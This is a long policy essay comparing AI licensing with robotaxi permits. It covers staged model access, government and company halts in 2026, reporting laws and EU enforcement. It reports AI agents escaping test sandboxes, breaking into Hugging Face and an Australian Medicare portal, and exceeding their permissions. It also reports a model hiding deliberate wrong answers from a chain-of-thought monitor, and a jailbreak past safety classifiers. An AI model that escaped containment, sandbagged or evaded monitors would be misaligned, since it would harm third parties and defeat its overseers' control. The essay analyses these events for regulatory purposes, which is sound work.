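| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | Authorized security tests and research on flaws | Fewer refusals, internal use only, continued monitoring |
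| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organizations with a separate approval | A specialized cybersecurity model | Verified security setup and approved internet addresses |

### How these stages compare with robotaxi permits

Exposure to both models grew in steps, as exposure to robotaxis does under California's permits. Both developers also limited what their models would do, much as an operational design domain keeps a robotaxi off certain roads. These limits are harder to enforce than a freeway ban. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, so OpenAI depends on its other filters to catch what the model lets through.

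Both developers also limited what their models would do, much as an operational design domain keeps a robotaxi off certain roads. These limits are harder to enforce than a ban on freeways, because anyone can see whether a car is on a freeway. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, so OpenAI depends on its other filters to catch what the model does not refuse.

#### Who sets and judges the gate

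A robotaxi company designs many of its own tests, but the DMV decides whether it can move to the next permit stage. OpenAI wrote its own threshold, chose the tests, scored most of them and decided whether to release the model.

The biology tests show how much depends on these choices. OpenAI had used three tests for Critical biological capability. During Astra's assessment, it retired two and added three. It had a good reason to drop one, because early versions of the model had worked out from a label in the test files that each question had only one right answer. OpenAI set provisional pass marks for the new tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the Critical mark on all four current tests.

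The scoring method can also change the result. On a test for the lower level, called High, the threshold was 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI again made the cautious choice, using the higher figure and treating Astra as High. An outside regulator might have made the same choices, but it could also have required OpenAI to make them again for the next model.

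#### Potential for harm and a record of safe use

California gives a robotaxi company more freedom after its cars have driven a set distance and the DMV has reviewed the results. Under a capability threshold, by contrast, a better score leads to tighter restrictions. The score measures what a model could do if misused, not how often people have used it to cause harm.

The closest equivalent in California's rules is the higher mileage minimum for heavy trucks. A truck's weight determines how much evidence the DMV requires, and the miles driven supply some of it. Astra's Critical rating similarly determined how strong its safeguards had to be, but OpenAI did not require a minimum period of safe outside use before the public release. On the day the first organizations got Astra, OpenAI announced that the public would get it within days, which left little time to learn from their use of it.

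A regulator could combine the two by using a capability test to decide how strict the conditions should be, then letting the developer add users only after a set number of tasks with few serious failures. Developers already collect some of the necessary data, such as confirmed jailbreaks and accounts banned for misuse. As with San Francisco's proposal for robotaxis, the regulator would have to choose the thresholds and would still miss some of the harm.

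Another weakness of capability tests is that a model might deliberately perform badly. OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behavior reliably. Astra hid its errors only when told to, so this is not evidence that it cheated on its real assessments. But the result does make a low score on a future capability test weaker evidence that a model is safe to release.

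#### Early users with more capability

Early robotaxi passengers usually get a more limited service than later ones, perhaps only on slow streets in good weather. The first users of Mythos, however, could do more than the public can now, because Anthropic trusted them with its strongest cybersecurity model and blocked much cybersecurity work in the version it later offered to everyone.

This makes the early stage weak evidence about the later one. A robotaxi on a quiet street in Oakland meets ordinary pedestrians, who behave much like those it will meet when the service grows. Project Glasswing's partners were security professionals who wanted to fix their own software. Even a perfect record among them would be little help in predicting how often strangers would try to get past Fable's classifiers, or how often they would succeed.

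Giving trusted users access also carries risks. OpenAI plans for stolen accounts and work outside the approved purpose, and anyone who steals a Daybreak Red account gets a model that refuses fewer requests. A license would therefore need separate conditions for trusted users and the public. For trusted users, a regulator could check how the developer verifies identities and detects stolen accounts. For the public version, the regulator would need evidence from people trying to defeat the safeguards, such as outside testers with enough time and access.

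## Models withdrawn or held back in 2026

Because Anthropic and OpenAI run their strongest models on computers they control, they can withdraw access as well as widen it. The table compares five halts between June and October 2026. The US government ordered the first, and the companies chose the other four. Several involved reinforcement learning (RL), training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results.

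| Halt | Who decided, and on what evidence | What stopped | What continued | What had to be shown before resuming | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12–30 | The Commerce Department, after a report of a way around Fable's safeguards | All use of both models | Anthropic's other models | Safeguards that satisfied the department | The department, including its AI testing center |
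| OpenAI's pause announced in August | OpenAI, after its agents broke into another company's systems | RL training on models meant for release, for two weeks, and the largest planned run until August 28 | Smaller training runs, some evaluations and customer products | Secure research environments, wider monitoring and more evidence of alignment | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's pause in September | OpenAI, after a research model gained limited internet access | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Service to customers | Additional safeguards that OpenAI trusted | OpenAI |
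| Anthropic's halt in the summer | Anthropic, which had found that its models breached three organizations during tests | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Lower-risk training | Conditions that Anthropic set | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, after internal alignment tests | The public release planned for October | GPT-6 Astra, the earlier version | Conditions that OpenAI set | OpenAI |

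### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It did so through export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain from American companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model.

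The order restricted only some users, based on their nationality. However, Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, so the order shut down the whole service and American customers lost access too. The DMV's freeway ban on Waymo did not have this problem, because Waymo could tell when its cars were on a freeway.

The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers little they did not already have.

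The tests came from a company that wanted its model back in use, but the government's case is harder to assess. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. By contrast, the order to Cruise listed four legal grounds, and the company had 60 days to request a hearing.

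Written reasons would have been especially useful here because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, by Frenkel and Swanson, reports that the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk in March and that Anthropic had sued. The dispute does not show that the June order was political, but outsiders had little evidence for checking whether it was.

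A short halt was defensible, since the model had been public for three days and nobody could yet be sure what else the technique would unlock. But Anthropic had a first comparison with other models ready on the day of the order, so a halt of more than two weeks needed better evidence. Anthropic also warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, since every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

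### The terms of its return

The models returned in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 but did not clear Fable 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

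Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If Anthropic is reporting the center's view accurately, that view weakens the case for keeping Fable offline until the new classifier was ready.

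Beyond the jailbreak, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of future models, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

This was close to a revocable release license. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to The Tribune's *US lifts export controls on Anthropics Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. But the terms came in a letter to one company after its product was on the market, and other developers could not tell from them what requirements their own models would have to meet.

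An agreed measure of severity might have shortened the dispute. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets attackers do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right. A regulator could use such scores but would need to decide for itself which score justifies a suspension.

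The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers." A license could meet that objection by setting conditions, such as identity checks, for an access tier and letting the developer admit anyone who meets them.

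### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each workload before letting it resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (RL) training on its latest models for two weeks. The company's largest planned RL run remained on hold. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

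Before starting the largest run, OpenAI wanted to test its safeguards on smaller runs and collect more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It published no passing threshold for those tests. On September 1, OpenAI reported that it had started the run on August 28, after putting its new security requirements in place, while still holding back some smaller experiments.

The new monitoring system came with a more specific rule. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Like a permit, this rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, although OpenAI still decides whether the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, an expense that a competitor could reduce by monitoring less.

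Despite these measures, a second escape occurred in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not announce the resumption until October 23.

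OpenAI had tested its defenses by telling teams of AI agents to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before resuming. It reported no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a modest standard for models unusually good at finding difficult flaws.

The outside checks were limited. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, had found several weaknesses during a separate pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI did not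 need agreement from the reviewers or anyone else to restart.

### Anthropic's halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic found similar failures in its own testing. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

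A developer that halts evaluations learns less about its models while the tests are off. OpenAI dealt with this problem by moving safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first. A regulator that ordered a halt would need a similar exception for the tests its next decision depended on.

OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

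Of the five halts, this one most resembles a performance-based gate, because a poor test result stopped a release. However, OpenAI chose the test and decided what counted as a poor result. On November 17, seven weeks after news of the shelving, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. A licensing authority could have demanded the results of the failed test and required the same tests for the successor.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

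Anthropic had once made a broader promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

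The company reasoned that if one developer paused to add safety measures while its competitors carried on, that developer would lose its position and the pause might do little to reduce the danger.

The trouble with this argument is that a promise to pause matters most in a close race. A company with a long lead loses little by pausing and might do so without a promise. One with competitors just behind it has the strongest reason to keep going, and the new policy no longer requires it to pause. A promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it would hurt its business is also a poor basis for anyone else's plans.

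Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work within months of the AI policy publication Transformer reporting the change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The headline was premature, but the pauses lasted weeks and left much of each company's work running, so they are weak evidence that either company would stop for a year while a competitor overtook it.

Anthropic's argument is also a good reason to require developers to have a license. If a regulator could stop every developer at the same threshold, a cautious company would not fall behind by stopping. This would not help against competitors outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

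OpenAI can change its own rules too. In August it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wanted the framework to cover training as well as release, so the new version may well be stricter. A robotaxi company cannot rewrite the conditions of its DMV permit, even to make them stricter.

### Taking a model away from its customers

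The Fable suspension showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly. On the day the order arrived, Anthropic announced that it was cutting off access.

Withdrawing a model quickly is hard on customers who have built it into their own products. Unlike a robotaxi passenger, who can call another taxi, a bank may need weeks to replace a model inside its software. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every internal tool, coding environment and automated agent that might send requests to the suspended models, and added that a replacement might need a new review before they could use it.

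A license could reduce this damage by requiring developers to keep an older approved model available, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8. For non-urgent faults, the regulator could also give notice before a restriction takes effect. The DMV usually gives robotaxi companies 30 days' notice.

### Harm before release

A license that applied only to releases would have covered Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Astra, but not the other three cases, in which models did harm or escaped their limits during training and testing. Such damage could happen before a developer applied to release the model.

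According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company allowed limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, then paused access when the model failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI used those failures to design new tests. Limited internal use therefore provides some of the evidence needed for a release decision, but it also exposes other systems to an unapproved model.

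OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework applies to models that the company has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases," for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by late September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Even the simpler documentation could support a license if an authority could read it and refuse to let the run continue.

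An AI training environment is supposed to protect outsiders from a model, as a closed test course protects them from a driverless car, but this protection failed repeatedly in 2026. A developer license could therefore begin when a model with strong cybersecurity skills first runs code on a system that might connect to the internet, which would be the equivalent of a car's first trip on a public road.

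Approving every training run separately would probably overwhelm a regulator, since a large developer runs many at once. The regulator could instead approve the developer's containment and monitoring, and keep the power to stop any run after a failure. But it would first have to learn of the failure, and the only people who know may be the developer and, if they notice, the people whose systems the model enters.

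## OpenAI's late disclosure of the Medicare breach and the reporting laws

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company searched its earlier training and test runs for similar failures. It found that in June one of its agents had broken into a website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told the Australian government in September, 83 days after the breach and about four weeks after its staff had recorded it.

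### From the breach to the hearing

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarizes the most detailed timeline, which comes from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages released in November. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of a public model. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened on June 18 in California, which was early on June 19 in Australia.

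OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. According to the email, the model had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password. It had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, and it offered the agency a briefing.

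Services Australia did not notice the email until the following afternoon, about 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The government was therefore responsible for some of the later delay.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

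### Why notice took so long

OpenAI did not know about the breach for nearly eight of the twelve weeks, and found it only by going back through billions of agent runs. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during testing, with an alarm for unauthorized internet contact.

The other four weeks are harder to excuse. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). But a first warning needed only a few facts, and the agency confirmed the flaw the day after it began checking. Kwon also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. That may explain why the email went to a security inbox instead of a minister, but not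 why it took a month to send.

OpenAI now promises to notify affected organizations even before it fully understands an incident. Shortly before the hearing, it alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. A short deadline is therefore practical, at least when monitoring catches the breach quickly.

During those four weeks, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The Medicare agent used a different, unreleased model, but its breach was evidence about how well OpenAI contained its agents. A licensing authority would have wanted that evidence before allowing either step. OpenAI's Sam Altman also met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the notification, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Altman may not have known about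 the breach by then.

No Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to notify the government. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion. Australia's privacy law requires many organizations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold, but OpenAI's agent had entered someone else's system and, by OpenAI's account, reached no personal records.

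Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The DMV could learn about the dragging from another agency when Cruise left it out of its briefings, but Services Australia had no such source for the breach.

### Three laws on reporting and truthfulness

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on developers of frontier models. The EU AI Act imposes similar duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. All three laws cover OpenAI, although not necessarily every model it trains.

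| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| What a developer must report | Critical safety incidents | Largely the same incidents as in California | Serious incidents |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
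| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| False or misleading statements | Banned if they are material and concern catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or compliance with its own safety framework | A similar ban | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to official requests |
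| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

#### California

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
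- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The Medicare breach does not fit any of SB 53's definitions of a reportable incident. It injured nobody, and the public accounts describe an agent breaking into a third party's server, not deceiving OpenAI. If the breach had counted, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 27, two weeks before it emailed Australia. Even then, SB 53 would have required a report to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to Services Australia.

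SB 53's ban on misleading statements would not have helped either. Nobody has shown that the September email was false, and OpenAI's silence before it was not a statement. The ban also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

#### New York

Even if RAISE had been in force, it would probably not have required a report about the Medicare breach, because it defines an incident much as California's law does. If the breach had qualified, RAISE would have required a report by August 15. The reporting period begins once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A developer therefore could not wait until it understood everything, which was the first reason Kwon gave for the delay.

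#### The European Union

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days depending on the harm. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, so OpenAI's would have been August 17.

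OpenAI probably had no duty in Europe to report the breach. The breach caused no known harm of the kinds listed in the Act, it happened outside the EU, and OpenAI had not released the model. These facts outweigh the argument for applying the deadline, which is that an agent ran its own instructions on a government server.

The EU comes closest to requiring candor because it can fine a developer for giving an "incomplete" answer. But it has to ask first, and no official could have asked about the Medicare portal before knowing that something had happened there.

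All three laws focus mainly on severe harm. California's DMV also learns about smaller problems, such as robotaxis that block traffic. An AI regulator that heard only about deaths and billion-dollar losses would miss most of the early warnings.

### Fines and permission to operate

These laws penalize violations with fines, though the EU also has a separate power to restrict a model. Under SB 53 or RAISE, a developer that pays its fine can keep training and selling its models. A robotaxi company that misleads the DMV can lose its permit, and losing its permit cost Cruise far more than the penalties it paid.

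A $1 million penalty is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. But the largest possible EU fine, 3% of turnover, would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, which could be a strong deterrent even without a license.

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. According to the complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

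The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents as one violation, the total would be at least $265,000. A court could count differently, for example by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The court orders California is seeking could have more effect than the money, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models. But the state would have to persuade a judge first, while the DMV can act against a robotaxi company before any hearing.

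OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

### The case for candor as a license condition

A license could require a developer to be candid about any failure that bears on the safety of its models. If the developer concealed such a failure, the regulator could restrict or suspend the license.

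A strong sanction is especially important when outsiders are unlikely to discover a failure. Suppose reporting a breach would cost a developer $10 million in lost business and extra safeguards, and there is a 5% chance someone else would reveal it. A developer that cared only about money would stay silent unless the penalty for concealment exceeded about $200 million. SB 53's maximum fine is far too low to deter concealment in this example, but losing permission to sell a major model could easily cost that much.

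When a company conceals one failure, as Cruise did, its other evidence becomes doubtful. A fine would not resolve that doubt, so it may be reasonable to halt a training run or a release until someone outside the company has checked the records, even if the breach did little damage.

This condition would have required OpenAI to tell its regulator in August about the Medicare breach. If OpenAI had not done so, the regulator could have kept the company's agents off the internet until outsiders had reviewed the company's records. That would have been more proportionate than withdrawing ChatGPT from the public.

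### The case against it

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach because it chose to look for breaches. A company might search less thoroughly, keep fewer records or ask lawyers to control the investigation if any discovery could put its license at risk. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. That is reassuring only if its search was good, and a regulator that rewarded companies for finding nothing, without examining how they searched, would encourage poor searches.

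Lowering the cost of reporting can discourage concealment, as harsher penalties can. In the example above, if that cost fell from $10 million to $1 million, the penalty needed to discourage concealment would fall from $200 million to $20 million. American aviation uses this approach. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a license suspension, although the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

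Australia may do something similar. On November 10, its government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach, but did not publish the review's findings. One recommendation is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behavior and cyber incidents involving AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would create an AI regulator able to impose significant penalties. Companies that report on time should get some protection from those penalties, according to Head Topics.

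Leniency for prompt reports does not help if a company avoids looking for problems, so a license would also need to require monitoring, set a minimum period for keeping logs, and let outsiders check a sample of them. A company that honestly missed a breach could then keep its license if it had followed these rules, but not if it had switched off its monitors.

Defining a complete report is harder. A robotaxi company knows what a collision is, but an AI developer may have billions of agent runs, and its staff may not recognize a new kind of failure until a worse example appears. It is also unclear whether a full account of the Medicare breach would have to include the agent's unsuccessful attempt at the health institute. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 in California's complaint could be evidence of concealment, or it could partly reflect different definitions of losing control. If the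 reporting duty is too vague, officials could punish one company for an omission they overlook in another.

A regulator could reduce this problem by listing events that a developer must always report, such as an agent entering an outside computer without permission or disabling its own monitoring. The first report could be due within 72 hours and contain only what the developer knew at the time, with corrections to follow. The developer would also have to report any failure not on the list that its staff recognized as a serious safety problem. The regulator could reserve suspension for developers that knowingly hid such a problem or failed to correct a report they knew was wrong.

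## The EU's power to restrict a model, and the limits of jurisdiction

The EU already has a power that resembles the DMV's power to suspend a robotaxi permit, except that developers do not need the EU's approval before releasing a model. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has been able to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and to fine a developer that refuses. It acts through its AI Office, which supervises these models under the EU AI Act.

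### Who has to comply

The European Commission explains that the rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the legal definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, making a model available means supplying it in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity," for payment or free of charge. The rules therefore apply to OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, and to a Chinese company that offers Europeans a free chatbot as part of its business.

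The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building one, and must assess and reduce the risks, but it decides for itself when to release the model. For models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, the Commission gets full enforcement powers only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

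### From a request for information to a recall

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". If those fail, the Office can use its formal powers. The table draws on the Commission's official texts of *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, and on the procedural rules it adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

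| Power | What the Commission can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Ask for documents and answers | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint independent experts to do so | Too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Interim measures (procedural rules) | Act urgently, including by keeping a model off the market | A risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the developer broke the Act |
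| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Request compliance, safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | A "necessary and appropriate" measure; for safeguards, also a serious concern based on an evaluation |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent violation, and a chance for the developer to respond |

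The Commission's power to evaluate models goes further than the DMV's review of robotaxis, which relies mostly on the company's own account. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would help keep the tests secret. Before appointing an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months.

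Article 93 lets the Commission request corrective measures, which makes them weaker than the word "recall" suggests. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine, whereas a robotaxi company that loses its permit has no legal right to keep driving. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks them or the model's risks change significantly. The Commerce Department's terms for the return of Claude Fable 5 worked similarly, but the EU procedure is set out in law.

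Interim measures come closest to prior approval, because they can stop a release before it happens. But the Commission needs initial evidence of a violation to impose them, while the DMV can act on an imminent hazard alone. The difference may be small in practice, since a model's danger could be evidence that its developer had not reduced the risks properly.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to reply to its findings. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This gives developers an independent review that the DMV's own hearings do not provide.

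### What the Commission has done so far

By early December 2026, the Commission had used only the first of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents AI developers in their dealings with the AI Office. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

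The Commission then turned to the OpenAI and Anthropic models that had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On November 6, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

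The companies' replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not restricted a model or fined anyone.

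This is much slower than the DMV, which suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash in San Francisco. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission gained its powers only after the Hugging Face attack and first has to establish whether the AI Act covers models in testing. Staffing is another constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

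Politics may also slow the Commission down. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an advocacy group, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years, and in the first four the Commission only asked questions.

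### Two Italian orders

National authorities halted AI services before the Commission had the power to do so. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used European privacy law to act against ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025.

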